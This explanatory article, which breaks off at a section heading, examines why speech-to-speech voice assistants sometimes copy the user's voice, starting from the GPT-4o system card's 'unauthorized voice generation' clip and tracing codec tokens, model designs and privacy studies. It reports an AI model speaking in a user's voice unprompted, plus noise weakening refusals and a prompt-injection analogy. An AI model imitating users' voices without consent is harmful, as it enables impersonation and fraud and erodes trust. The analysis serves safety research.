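# Why voice assistants may copy the user's voice when the audio is noisy or distorted

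## The 2024 GPT-4o incident and how speech-to-speech assistants work

Voice copying is a fault in which a voice assistant's speech becomes more like the user's voice, unprompted. It affects some speech-to-speech assistants, which use a single model to take in speech and generate speech without converting it to text in between. The best-known case appears in OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card*, a report on the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. OpenAI published the card on 8 August 2024, when only a small group of paying users had access to that mode.

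The web version of the card includes a short recording of a red teamer, a tester who looks for faults before release, talking with the assistant. The assistant breaks in with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice that sounds like the red teamer's. In the caption, OpenAI calls this an "example of unintentional voice generation" and gives no cause. Above the clip, it writes that it observed "rare instances" of such copying during testing. It classifies the fault as "unauthorized voice generation", a heading that also covers deliberate attempts to make the model speak in someone else's voice.

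### Where the link to noise comes from

OpenAI discusses noise in a footnote near the end of the page. The footnote is attached to the sentence about rare instances and does not mention the clip. In it, OpenAI writes that it "correlated some instances of this behavior" with short and often inaudible voice messages from the user. According to OpenAI, users often produce such messages when they are somewhere loud, for example driving with the phone in hands-free mode, or when they need to cough. The footnote adds that spoken conversations take more turns than typed chats, and that these turns are more often "truncated or malformed".

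OpenAI linked copying to short messages with little or no audible speech. Background noise can produce such a message, but so can a cough in a silent room. Noise might matter only because it makes the app send scraps of sound as if they were a user's turn, or it might also matter because it covers actual speech. OpenAI's wording fits both explanations. Cutting messages short in a quiet room would test the first, while adding noise to full sentences would test the second.

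This footnote appears only in the web page version of the card. The PDF and the version OpenAI posted as a paper include the sentence about rare instances, but that passage has no clip, caption or remark about noise. All three versions carry the same date, but the text differs. For instance, the share of answers to spoken prompts that were not unsafe is 1.0 on the web page and 0.93 in the other two. One text is evidently a revision of the other. Willison (2024), a software developer, picked out the clip as his favourite on his blog the same day, so it was online from the start, but it is unclear when OpenAI added the footnote.

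The firmer claim, that a noisy recording set off the copying, comes from the press. TechRadar's *It's not an echo* reported that "a noisy input triggered" the imitation, as if this came from the card. heise's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* was more careful, noting that OpenAI gave no reason for the copying in the clip and passing on Ars Technica's suspicion that background noise was to blame. The heise article likens this to prompt injection, an attack in which text planted in a model's input overrides the developer's instructions. In this comparison, birdsong or traffic would have the same effect by accident. This mechanism is a guess that nobody had publicly tested on GPT-4o when the article appeared. The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick* stays closest of the three to what OpenAI wrote. It described the clip without naming a cause and reported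 OpenAI's remarks on noise and echo separately, as a general safety matter.

Two other claims from the same days need correcting. Willison called the copying a "(now fixed) bug", but OpenAI wrote in the card that it "still exists as a weakness of the model" and that a separate classifier ends the conversation when it happens. heise reported that the risk was higher in languages other than English, but OpenAI's statement was that the classifier may end more conversations than necessary in those languages. OpenAI gave no figures on whether the model itself copies voices more often in them.

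### How much the evidence can carry

OpenAI's whole public account of unprompted voice copying in GPT-4o consists of one clip, the word "rare" and one footnote. This is enough to show that the fault exists, but it is only weak evidence that noise causes it.

The word "rare" could describe a fault in one conversation out of a hundred or one out of a million, which is a large difference for a product with millions of users. OpenAI does not report how many episodes of copying it counted, how many conversations it searched to find them, or which testing phase the clip comes from. According to OpenAI, more than 100 outside testers, who between them spoke 45 languages, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, in four phases with 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The model kept changing during that time. The first ten testers had early versions and held single-turn conversations, and only the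 last group talked with it in real time through the actual iPhone app.

The correlation in the footnote has a similar gap. Showing that short, inaudible messages go together with copying requires knowing how common such messages are when no copying happens. Suppose, for illustration, that one user message in five is short and hard to hear. If one episode of copying in five also followed such a message, the two would be unrelated. If four episodes in five did, copying would be 16 times as common after a short, inaudible message as after any other. OpenAI writes that it correlated "some instances" of copying with such messages, which is compatible with either case. The company may well have made the comparison internally, but it has published no numbers from one.

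Even a strong correlation between noise and copying would not show that noise causes the copying. People who talk to an assistant while driving differ from people at a desk in more than the noise around them. They use a different microphone, sit further from it, interrupt more and may speak in shorter phrases. Researchers could isolate the effect of noise by playing a model the same sentence twice, once clean and once with added noise, and comparing the voices in its replies. OpenAI reports no such test in the system card. Most of its spoken tests started from written questions, which it turned into speech with Voice Engine, its own text-to-speech system. OpenAI warns that tests of this kind may miss background noise, cross-talk and differences in intonation. It also scored most answers from transcripts, which don't record the voice, so those scores could not have revealed copying. The card's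 percentages on unauthorized voices measure how well OpenAI's classifier catches a wrong voice, not how often the model produces one.

The footnote still deserves some weight because the people who wrote it could look at the recordings, which outsiders cannot. Details like hands-free driving and the need to cough suggest that somebody went through actual cases. The footnote also explains why most of OpenAI's own tests might have missed the link, since they used synthetic speech from Voice Engine, which has no coughs or driving noise. The link is a good lead, but confirming it would take a controlled comparison.

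People often bring a different passage of the card into this discussion. Under "audio robustness", OpenAI reports "anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness" when the input audio was of low quality or contained background noise or echoes. It saw similar decreases when someone or something interrupted the model while it was speaking. Safety robustness means how reliably the model follows its safety training, for example by refusing a harmful request. OpenAI lists this among the problems for which its countermeasures were still immature. It does not mention voices in that passage or connect it to the clip.

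OpenAI trained GPT-4o to keep to its approved voices and treats departures from them as a safety matter. If noise weakens trained safety behaviour in general, it could weaken this behaviour too. That is plausible, but it is an inference from evidence that OpenAI itself calls anecdotal. Holding a voice steady is also quite a different task from refusing a request. Refusing depends on understanding what the user wants, which noise plainly makes harder. Holding a voice steady depends on ignoring how the user sounds, and it is not obvious whether noise makes that harder or easier. A noisy recording gives the model a worse sample of the user's voice, which might even make a good copy less likely.

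### What later developers have published

Documentation for newer voice models does not always show whether they still copy users' voices. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) says that model cards are meant to provide essential information, including known limitations and safety performance. But in the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a model for real-time spoken conversation, the "Known Limitations" entry only refers readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 2026). The entry itself does not mention voice copying.

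OpenAI has since updated its speech-to-speech line twice. In *Introducing gpt-realtime* (August 2025), OpenAI presented a speech-to-speech model for businesses that want to build voice agents, and advertised more natural and expressive speech. The *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026) covers two models that OpenAI describes as full-duplex. A full-duplex model is a speech-to-speech model that listens and speaks at the same time. It decides from moment to moment whether to answer or keep listening, rather than waiting for the user's turn to end.

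In the 2024 footnote, OpenAI linked copying to turns that arrive cut off or nearly empty. A full-duplex model receives the user's audio continuously, so it no longer has to treat a cough as a separate turn that needs an answer. This may remove the circumstance OpenAI noticed, or it may make the problem worse, because the user's voice and the room's noise keep coming in while the assistant is speaking. Someone would have to repeat the 2024 observation on full-duplex models to find out whether it holds for them.

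### From a chain of parts to a single model

Older voice assistants could hardly have made this mistake because they used a cascade, with separate parts for recognising speech, composing the answer as text, and synthesising speech. Suppose a user with a heavy cold asks, "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" The speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a text model composes the reply "Yes, from about noon", and a synthesiser reads it aloud in the assistant's voice. Only text passes from one part to the next, so the sound of the user's cold, the user's apparent age and the hum of the fridge don't reach the synthesiser. It has nothing of the user's voice to copy unless a developer deliberately gives it a recording.

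Chaining separate models adds delay, because each must do its work before the next can finish. It also loses information, because the text model receives no sign that the user sounded worried or was joking. *OpenAI Reveals Its Most Advanced AI Speech Model Ever* (Jackson, 2025) contrasts services that combine separate speech-to-text and text-to-speech models with OpenAI's newer interface, which cuts the delay by working as one speech-to-speech system. GPT-4o can respond to speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, and takes 320 on average, which OpenAI compares to the response time of people in conversation. It uses one neural network for all inputs and outputs, so there is no longer a layer of plain text between the user's voice and the assistant's.

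To handle sound, a network of this kind needs it in a form it can predict. A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. At 24,000 numbers per second, a common rate for speech, two seconds of sound take 48,000 numbers. Predicting them one at a time is slow, and most of the detail in them is of no use to a listener. A neural codec is a network that solves this by compressing sound into discrete codes and rebuilding sound from them, somewhat as a JPEG file stands in for a photograph.

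A codec might cut speech into 12.5 slices per second and describe each slice with eight codes, each chosen from a fixed list of 2,048 possibilities. Two seconds of speech would then take 200 codes instead of 48,000 numbers. Each code takes 11 bits, so the stream would need 1,100 bits per second, about 1/350 of the 384,000 that the original needs at 16 bits per number. The codes must still hold enough detail for a listener to recognise the speaker in the rebuilt speech, and they usually hold some of the background noise as well.

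Each of these codes is an audio token: one of the discrete codes that a speech-to-speech model reads and predicts. Audio tokens do for sound what word fragments do for a text model. A spoken "yes" of half a second would take about 50 of them with the codec just described, and another speaker's "yes" would come out as a different 50. The model produces its answer one token after another, and each time it works out which token is likely to come next given all those before it. In symbols, the probability of a whole sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T is the product

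p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

where the bar means "given". Models that work like this go by the name autoregressive, and OpenAI uses that word for GPT-4o. It does not describe in the card how GPT-4o encodes sound, so the picture of a codec and audio tokens is an inference from that word and from the way other developers build such models. In an ordinary conversation, the tokens that come "before" include the user's own speech.

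### The assistant's own voice, and how to tell two voices apart

A preset voice is the voice the developer has chosen for the assistant. OpenAI created ChatGPT's preset voices with voice actors, and heise counted four at the time of the incident. OpenAI later added two more, Cedar and Marin, with gpt-realtime. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists 30 voices in 24 languages. The user or the business running the service picks a voice and expects to hear it until someone changes the setting.

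In a cascade, the preset voice is the synthesiser's voice. A speech-to-speech model has no separate synthesiser, and a network that can speak in 30 voices can presumably speak in others, so the developer has to specify which one to use. For GPT-4o, OpenAI puts a sample of the chosen voice in the system message, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user does not see. OpenAI also trained the model to answer in that voice and runs a classifier that blocks output in any other.

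A listener can judge by ear whether an assistant has strayed from its preset voice. Researchers who need to compare thousands of recordings use a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from speech that is similar for recordings of the same person. A neural network trained on many speakers produces the list, which is meant to reflect who is talking and not which words they use. Real embeddings have a hundred numbers or more, but in a simplified example with three, the user's voice might give (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the assistant's answer (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), and the preset voice (0.1, 0.9, 0.2).

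The usual way to compare two such lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This cosine is the speaker similarity of two recordings, and a higher value means the voices are more alike. In the example, the answer has a similarity of 0.98 to the user, while the preset voice has a similarity of only 0.28 to the user and about 0.40 to the answer. This would be a clear case of copying. Real results are rarely this clear, because noise, a poor microphone or a very short clip all distort the scores.

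Noise needs a measure too. The signal-to-noise ratio is how much stronger the speech is than the background noise, in decibels. If P stands for the power of a sound, the ratio is

10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise).

When speech has a hundred times the power of the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is 20 decibels. At ten times the power it is 10, at equal power it is 0, and below 0 the noise is stronger than the speech. Someone talking close to a phone in a quiet room might reach 30 decibels, while a driver using a dashboard microphone on a motorway might get only a few.

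The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't capture many recording problems. An echo is a delayed copy of the speech, and whether it counts as speech or noise is a matter of convention. An overloaded microphone, or a phone connection that drops pieces of sound, damages the speech without adding background noise. The ratio also has no meaningful value for a message that contains no speech, which is the kind OpenAI described in its footnote. A study that adds noise to complete sentences, lowering the ratio from 20 decibels to 0, could miss that case.

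### Identity, accent and tone

"Copying" a user can mean several things, but here voice copying means copying the user's vocal identity, which makes a voice recognisable as one person's. For example, an assistant whose preset voice is that of a woman with an American accent might answer a user from Glasgow in a voice that the user's own family would mistake for the user's. Vocal identity depends largely on the speaker's body, such as the length of the throat and the size of the vocal folds, and partly on habit.

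The woman's voice might also stay recognisably hers while her vowels become Scottish. The assistant has then taken on an accent, the pattern of pronunciation shared by people from one place or group. Or she might keep her voice and accent but speed up and become curt, because the assistant has picked up the user's tone. Style matching is when an assistant keeps its own voice but takes on the user's accent, tone, pace or loudness. Few developers would want the assistant's vocal identity to change, but they may want some style matching, because people adjust to each other in this way all the time and it is good manners to answer a slow, gentle question slowly and gently.

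The assistant could also answer in the voice of a third person, neither the user nor the preset. This would be voice drift without copying. Voice drift is any movement of the assistant's speech away from its preset voice, so copying is one kind of drift. If an assistant's voice shifts when the input is noisy or distorted, that shows drift, but it shows copying only if the voice moves towards the user's.

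OpenAI's caption describes the second voice in the clip as similar to the tester's, so the incident counts as copying of identity. The model may also have copied the tester's accent and pace, since a full imitation usually includes all three. Elsewhere, the card reports that red teamers sometimes heard the model speak a language other than English with a non-native accent. OpenAI treats this as a limitation of the model's speech in those languages and does not link it to how the testers spoke, so an unexpected accent in the output need not have come from the user.

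### Why copying matters

The actors behind ChatGPT's preset voices worked with OpenAI on them, but a user who asks about the weather has made no such agreement, and neither has a passenger whose voice the microphone happens to catch. The most obvious objection to copying is therefore the lack of consent, which applies even if nobody else hears the result. Impersonation is a more serious danger, though an accidental copy falls short of it. OpenAI warns that a model able to speak in the voice of an uploaded clip could help with fraud and the spread of false information. In the 2024 incident the assistant was talking to the person it imitated, who was unlikely to be fooled. But the incident showed that the model can copy a voice without being asked, which gives people who want to make it do so deliberately a reason to try. Businesses can also now connect OpenAI's gpt-realtime to ordinary phone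 lines, where several people may share a call and a sudden change of voice could mislead one of them. Copying may also weaken users' trust. A user who hears their own voice come back in mid-sentence, an effect heise called uncanny, may reasonably wonder what the company keeps of their speech, even if it keeps nothing beyond the conversation itself. The safeguard against copying has a drawback too, because it works by ending the conversation. If noise does make copying more likely, people who rely on hands-free use in loud places will lose more of their calls than people in quiet offices.

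## How the user's voice can reach the assistant's output

A speech-to-speech model computes its answer from the user's audio tokens, which encode the sound of the user's voice as well as the words. Whether that voice can reappear in the answer depends on the model's design and training. OpenAI has published little about how GPT-4o works internally. The research lab Kyutai has released its full-duplex model Moshi with a detailed description, so the voice's path from input to output is easier to trace in Moshi.

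### From the microphone to the answer

Suppose a user takes about two seconds to ask Moshi, "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" The microphone audio first goes through Mimi, the neural codec described in *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré et al., 2024). Mimi divides the audio into 80-millisecond slices, or 12.5 per second, and represents each slice with eight codes, so the question becomes about 200 audio tokens.

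The tokens go into a large transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes in 17 tokens for each slice: eight for the user's audio, eight for Moshi's own audio, and one for the text of what Moshi is saying. The network looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds the 17 lists together. It then uses this sum and the sums for slices from about the previous four minutes to compute a new list that represents the conversation so far.

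A smaller transformer uses that list to predict Moshi's next slice, first the text token and then the eight audio tokens one by one. Mimi's decoder turns the audio tokens into 80 milliseconds of sound, and the cycle repeats. Moshi's audio tokens decode to near silence while the user is speaking and Moshi is quiet, and to speech when Moshi answers.

In symbols, a speech-to-speech model keeps estimating

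p(a_t | v, u₁, …, u_{t−1}, a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

In this formula, a_t is the assistant's audio tokens in slice t, u₁ to u_{t−1} are the user's audio tokens so far, and a₁ to a_{t−1} are the model's own earlier audio tokens. The system voice sample is v, such as the recording of the preset voice that OpenAI gives GPT-4o. Moshi has no such sample and keeps its voice only because of its training, so its formula has no v. Most models also condition on text, but the formula omits it because text carries no voice.

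The user's voice is among the conditions because it is part of u. It has to be there if the assistant is to answer a worried question differently from a cheerful one. An assistant that never copied anyone would satisfy

p(voice of a_t | v, all earlier u, all earlier a) = p(voice of a_t | v, all earlier a),

which means that its voice would not depend on who was asking. Its words would still depend on u, and so might its tone. Nothing in the structure of Moshi's network enforces this equation. The model has to learn it from training conversations in which users' voices vary and the assistant's voice does not.

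Moshi draws its tokens at random according to the estimated probabilities, so it sometimes picks an unlikely one. Suppose a model begins one answer in a thousand with tokens that fit the user's voice better than its own. Those tokens become part of the earlier audio a, on which the next prediction depends, and speech that starts in one voice normally continues in it. A single unlikely draw could therefore put a whole sentence in the user's voice. This would explain why copying is rare but lasts for whole phrases once it starts, though it is an inference from how such models generate speech.

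### Which tokens carry words and which carry voice

One of Mimi's eight codes is a semantic token, and the other seven are acoustic tokens. Kyutai trained the semantic token to match the output of WavLM, a network that represents speech in a way that separates one speech sound from another. Despite the name, semantic tokens record sounds more than meanings, and Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, prefer to call them phonetic tokens. The acoustic tokens form a chain in which each one describes what the previous ones did not capture, like measuring a board in metres, then the remainder in centimetres, then in millimetres.

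*AudioLM* (2022) directly tests this division. It describes an early model that continues recorded speech and takes its semantic and acoustic tokens from two separate networks, so the two kinds can be compared. One test measured how often the tokens for a sound like "bit" were closer to those for "bet" than to those for another "bit" from the same speaker. This happened in 6.7% of cases with semantic tokens and 22.4% with acoustic ones. But sound rebuilt from acoustic tokens was much closer to the original recording than sound rebuilt from semantic tokens.

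*AudioLM* reports a test in which the model received only the semantic tokens of real recordings and generated the acoustic tokens itself. A speech recogniser got 6.0% of words wrong on the resulting audio, compared with 2.5% on the original recordings, but a classifier recognised the original speaker in only 3.2% of the results. When the model instead continued a three-second recording and had its acoustic tokens as well, the classifier recognised the speaker in 92.6% of the continuations. It recognised every speaker when the codec compressed and rebuilt the recordings without the model. The words are therefore encoded mainly in the semantic tokens and the voice mainly in the acoustic ones. According to the paper, the first few acoustic levels also carry the recording conditions, so the user's voice and the noise around it reach the model in the same tokens.

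Mimi probably separates semantic from acoustic information less cleanly than AudioLM does. Its decoder adds the semantic and acoustic parts together to rebuild the sound, and Kyutai describes no step that removes the voice from the semantic token. WavLM, the network this token is trained to match, is also the basis of a system for recognising speakers. Withholding the seven acoustic tokens from the model would therefore remove most of the user's voice but might leave some of it.

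In training, Kyutai also counted an error in a semantic token 100 times as much as an error in an acoustic one. This helps the model produce intelligible speech, but it penalises errors in the words far more than errors in the voice.

### Why this is the same ability as voice cloning

Software that clones a voice from a short sample can work by continuing speech. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, which treats speech synthesis as the prediction of codec codes. *VALL-E 2* (2024) sets out the procedure for its successor. The user supplies a recording of the target speaker, a transcript of it, and the new text. The system joins the transcript and the new text into one text, and a codec turns the recording into codes. The model then treats these codes as the beginning of a longer recording and predicts the rest, and the codec's decoder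 turns the predicted codes into sound. If x is the joined text and c the codes, each step estimates

p(c_t | x, c₀, …, c_{t−1}).

The model predicts audio codes that fit the ones before them, and codes in the same voice fit best, so it needs no separate instruction about whose voice to use. VALL-E also carried over the speaker's emotion and the acoustic environment from the sample, although no one had labelled these for it.

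In a conversation, the user's question takes much the same place as the voice sample given to a cloning system. Both are speech in the form of codes, placed just before the model has to speak. Unlike a cloning system, which should continue in the sample's voice, an assistant should answer in a different voice.

Models learn to continue speech in the same voice before they are trained as assistants. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a base model, which has only learned to predict what comes next in a large collection of audio. It continues a brief recording with the same speaker identity, timbre, rhythm and intonation, and with background sounds such as applause. Its developers also gave it excerpts from debates and interviews, where a realistic continuation sometimes has to switch speakers. A model trained on such material has to predict who speaks next as well as what they say. If an assistant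 built on it predicts the wrong speaker, it may continue the user's turn in the user's voice. The GPT-4o clip fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Developers also use the ability on purpose. In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) turned Moshi into a model that can take on any voice from a short sample. Before the conversation starts, they place the sample on the stream that normally carries Moshi's own audio and fill the user's stream with a steady 440-hertz tone. The model then treats the sample as its own earlier speech. After training on about 2,250 hours of synthetic dialogue, this version scored 0.57 for speaker similarity between the sample and its own speech, compared with 0.10 for the original Moshi, which has a fixed voice. A later public release reached 0.65.

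The training took only six hours on eight graphics processors, and a quarter of the data, still more than 500 hours, was enough for a similarity of 0.54. Moshi had probably learned much of the ability in its earlier training. Roy and colleagues compared the assistant's voice with the sample but not with the user's voice. Their scores therefore show that a voice on the assistant's stream strongly affects the output, but not whether a voice on the user's stream has any effect.

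### Five designs compared

Developers can restrict the path from the user's voice to the answer at several points. The table below compares five designs, including Qwen3-Omni from Alibaba's Qwen team and GLM-4-Voice from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University.

| Design | What the speech-generating part receives from the user | What sets the assistant's voice | Path for the user's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
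| One mixed stream of acoustic tokens (Moshi's first training stage) | Full audio tokens, in the same sequence as the model's own output | Whatever speech came before | Open |
| Separate user and assistant streams (finished Moshi) | Full audio tokens, on a stream of their own | Training on one actor's voice | Open, but training discourages its use |
| Language model feeding a speech generator (Qwen3-Omni) | Audio features from the language model, alongside the text of the answer | Preset voices; in Qwen3.5-Omni, also a voice prompt | Partly open, on purpose |
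| Speech tokens that keep mostly words (GLM-4-Voice) | Tokens with the words and some acoustic detail | A decoder fine-tuned on one speaker | Narrow for identity, wider for tone |
| Cascade | Text only | The synthesiser | Closed |

Putting all speakers on a single audio stream gives the least protection against copying the user's voice. Kyutai first trained Moshi this way on 7 million hours of audio, which taught it to continue any voice but gave it no fixed voice. An assistant trained only this way would have to infer which voice was its own from the sound alone or from markers between turns. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-4o puts the user and the assistant on separate streams.

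Kyutai then separated the streams. In the last stage of training, Moshi's side of each conversation was always in one actor's voice, while the user's side had a randomly chosen voice, so the user's voice didn't help the model predict Moshi's. Défossez and colleagues report that this kept Moshi in its own voice "almost surely", which they tested on generated conversations. The network still adds the lists for all 17 tokens together before the first layer, so both voices are in the same sum. Each stream has its own lookup tables, which let the network tell the voices apart but don't stop information passing from one to the other.

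In Qwen3-Omni, one network, the Thinker, writes the answer as text, and another, the Talker, generates the speech. The Talker doesn't have the same protection as a cascade because it receives more than the text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) explains that it also receives audio and visual features from the Thinker, partly for "preserving prosody/timbre in speech translation". Timbre is the quality that makes two voices sound different on the same note. Users may well want a translation to keep their timbre, but in an ordinary conversation the same features could carry it into the assistant's answer.

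The Talker can represent many voices. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (Chen, 2026) found that it works with 16 codes per 80-millisecond slice and that these match the first 16 levels of Kyutai's Mimi, twice as many as Moshi uses. However, the user's audio reaches the Thinker through a different encoder, so the Talker never gets the user's speech as codec codes that it could simply continue. About 90% of that encoder's training data was for speech recognition, which rewards keeping the words. The Talker would therefore have to reconstruct the user's voice from features made mainly for another purpose, and how much of the voice survives in them is an open question.

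The successor makes the voice sample v an explicit input. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate system prompt that gives the Talker its target voice. This prompt can contain codec codes from a recording, which allows voice cloning. The Talker still receives features from the conversation so that it can adapt its prosody, loudness and emotion. It has to learn to take the speaker's identity from the prompt and only the manner of speaking from the conversation, although both can contain information about a voice.

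GLM-4-Voice filters the user's voice when it encodes the input. In *GLM-4-Voice*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024) built the model's audio tokens from Whisper, a speech recogniser, and trained them to support accurate recognition. They say the tokens keep the words and "a part of acoustic information". Each token covers 80 milliseconds of audio, and the tokens total 175 bits per second, less than a sixth of Mimi's rate.

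That part could still include traces of the speaker. At 175 bits per second, each token has 14 bits, or about 16,000 possible values, compared with 2,048 for Mimi's semantic token. Arora and colleagues warn that phonetic tokens with too many possible values may start to encode features of the speaker, though they are discussing a slightly different kind of token.

In GLM-4-Voice, the decoder that turns predicted tokens into sound is a second barrier to the user's voice. It is separate from the language model, and Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned it on recordings of a single speaker. Even if the language model predicted tokens with a trace of the user's voice, the decoder would tend to render them in that speaker's voice. This barrier also depends on training, since the decoder had learned from many speakers before the fine-tuning. The user's tone can influence the reply more easily, because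 the model generates speech from both the text answer and the user's speech tokens so that it can adapt its tone and prosody.

Only the cascade's design prevents the user's voice from reaching the output. Its drawbacks are delay, the loss of the user's tone and, as Arora and colleagues note, errors that can build up from one part of the chain to the next. The four speech-to-speech designs let some of the sound through and rely on training to keep the user's identity out of the answer.

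### The user's identity inside two full-duplex models

*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, March 2026) measures how much of the user's identity gets into the hidden states of Moshi and SALM-Duplex, which are the lists of numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. The paper focuses on privacy because a company that stores or processes these numbers may be handling data that identifies people.

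The researchers used the published version of Moshi, which has 32 layers, and rebuilt SALM-Duplex with 20. They fed both models recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech, and extracted the hidden states at the first, middle and last layers, along with an average over all layers. For each model, they then trained a speaker-recognition network, acting as an attacker, to predict from the hidden states of two recordings whether the same person was speaking in both.

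The main result is the attacker's equal error rate. An attacker can mistake two people for one or one person for two, and a stricter threshold makes the first mistake less common and the second more common. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect attacker would score 0%.

Kuzmin and colleagues tested SALM-Duplex with two encoders for the user's audio. The original encoder comes from a speech recogniser. The replacement, like Mimi, produces tokens designed for rebuilding speech accurately. The table gives the equal error rates in per cent, and its last column covers input that the researchers anonymised first.

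| Model and encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer | All layers | All layers, anonymised input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, codec | 7.3 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 36.9 |
| SALM-Duplex, reconstruction tokens | 7.5 | 14.0 | 20.1 | 11.2 | 41.0 |
| SALM-Duplex, recogniser features | 24.6 | 28.6 | 32.1 | 28.5 | 34.6 |

An attacker can identify the speaker very well from Moshi's hidden states, and almost equally well from the first layer to the last. In both versions of SALM-Duplex, the attacker did worse in the later layers, so the network loses some information about the speaker as it processes the speech. With recogniser features, the attacker's error rate was 28.5%, about two and a half times as high as with reconstruction tokens. This supports the idea behind GLM-4-Voice that an encoder trained for recognition passes on less of the voice. But the error rate is still far below that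 of guessing, so this kind of encoder removes only some of the speaker's identity.

Attackers could also link a user's speech more easily as a conversation went on. Kuzmin and colleagues measured this with linkability, a score for how reliably an attacker can connect speech from the same person, where higher values mean less privacy. Without anonymisation, linkability rose sharply within the first few turns, both for Moshi and for SALM-Duplex with reconstruction tokens. This may be because the models build up a fuller representation of the user over time. A simpler explanation is that more turns contain more speech, which makes any speaker easier to recognise.

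For the anonymisation test, the researchers used Stream-Voice-Anon, a system that disguises a speaker's voice in real time. With Moshi and the original SALM-Duplex, they disguised the audio before it entered the model. With the other version of SALM-Duplex, they built the disguise into the encoder, which avoids turning the disguised speech into sound and encoding it again. The same encoder with the disguise switched off gave an error rate of 11.2%, so the rise to 41.0% came from the anonymisation, not the change of encoder.

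Anonymisation made the models' answers worse. Moshi's score for how closely the text of its answers matched reference answers in meaning fell from 0.50 to 0.39, and the original SALM-Duplex's fell from 0.59 to 0.55. Moshi also took 0.72 seconds to respond instead of 0.50, and its processing slowed from 17 times real time to 1.6 times, which is only just fast enough for live conversation. The protection weakened in longer conversations. After ten turns, Moshi's privacy score (one minus linkability) had dropped from 0.83 to 0.67.

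These error rates probably understate the leak, because a more sophisticated attacker could recover more, as Kuzmin and colleagues acknowledge. The linkability scores before and after anonymisation are not strictly comparable, because they come from different types of attacker. The recordings were of people reading aloud, from the parts of LibriSpeech labelled "clean", so the study can't show whether noise changes how much of the speaker's identity gets in.

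More basically, a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. The researchers trained the attacker specifically to find the speaker's identity, but Moshi may not use that information when it speaks, and so may not copy the voice. Another reason Moshi would represent the user's voice is that Kyutai trained it to predict both sides of the conversation, including the user's next tokens. It could hardly do this without representing how the user sounds. In live use, the system ignores these predictions and uses the user's real audio instead.

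So Moshi represents the user's voice in detail and is trained to generate speech in it, though on the user's stream. But its developers found that it almost always kept its own voice, which suggests that a model can hold detailed information about the user's voice without copying it. Moshi could still, in rare cases, fail to keep the two streams separate, and we can't rule this out from its hidden states alone.

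Kuzmin and colleagues came close to checking this directly in their anonymisation test. They had the same model respond to speech in the original voice and in a disguised one, then scored the text and timing of the answers but did not compare the voices. If the voice of the answers had changed with the voice of the questions, that would have been evidence of copying.

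## Why noise or distortion might make copying more likely

In 2024, OpenAI noticed a link between noisy audio and voice copying, but no published experiment appears to have tested it by varying the noise in a user's speech and measuring whose voice the assistant answers in. Some studies have added noise and scored the words of the answers, and others have tracked an assistant's voice over long conversations. At least four mechanisms could produce the link. All are hypotheses, but they predict copying in different circumstances, so experiments could tell them apart.

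### Finishing the user's sentence

Suppose a user says "Can you tell me how long the" and a passing lorry drowns out the rest. A person would ask the user to repeat the question. A speech-to-speech model learned early in its training to continue recordings, so it might instead finish the sentence in the user's voice by saying "drive to Leeds takes on a Friday".

If C stands for the model continuing the user's turn instead of answering it, the chance of copying splits into two parts:

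p(copy) = p(C) · p(copy | C) + p(not C) · p(copy | not C).

On this account, noise makes the model more likely to continue the user's turn, because it hides words and makes it harder to tell when the user stopped speaking. Once the model has started to continue the turn, it will probably use the user's voice whether the room is noisy or not.

If this is right, the passages in the user's voice should complete what the user was saying, which would be visible in a transcript. Cutting off a clean recording mid-sentence should cause about as much copying as noise does, while a steady hum behind a complete question with a clear ending should cause little. Moshi and other models that keep the user and the assistant on separate streams should copy less, because the rest of the user's sentence belongs on the user's stream.

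The truncated and nearly empty messages in OpenAI's footnote fit this explanation well, but the other evidence is indirect. *WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) found that background noise significantly lowered the quality of speech models' responses. But responses can get worse for many reasons, and mishearing a word is a more ordinary mistake than confusing whose turn it is. No study seems to count how often models continue an unclear turn.

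Transcripts would be enough for a first count of how often models finish another speaker's sentence, and some already exist. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) uses transcripts to sort models' reactions to overlapping speech into four groups: responding to it, resuming the earlier answer, expressing confusion, and saying something irrelevant or nothing. A reply that finished another speaker's sentence would probably fall into the last group and be counted with other irrelevant replies.

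Developers can train a model to respond better to unclear speech. Kyutai's training data for Moshi included conversations in which the user garbles a word and Moshi asks them to repeat or clarify it. If the passages spoken in the user's voice were mostly ordinary answers to complete questions, this explanation would fail.

### Audio tokens the model rarely saw in training

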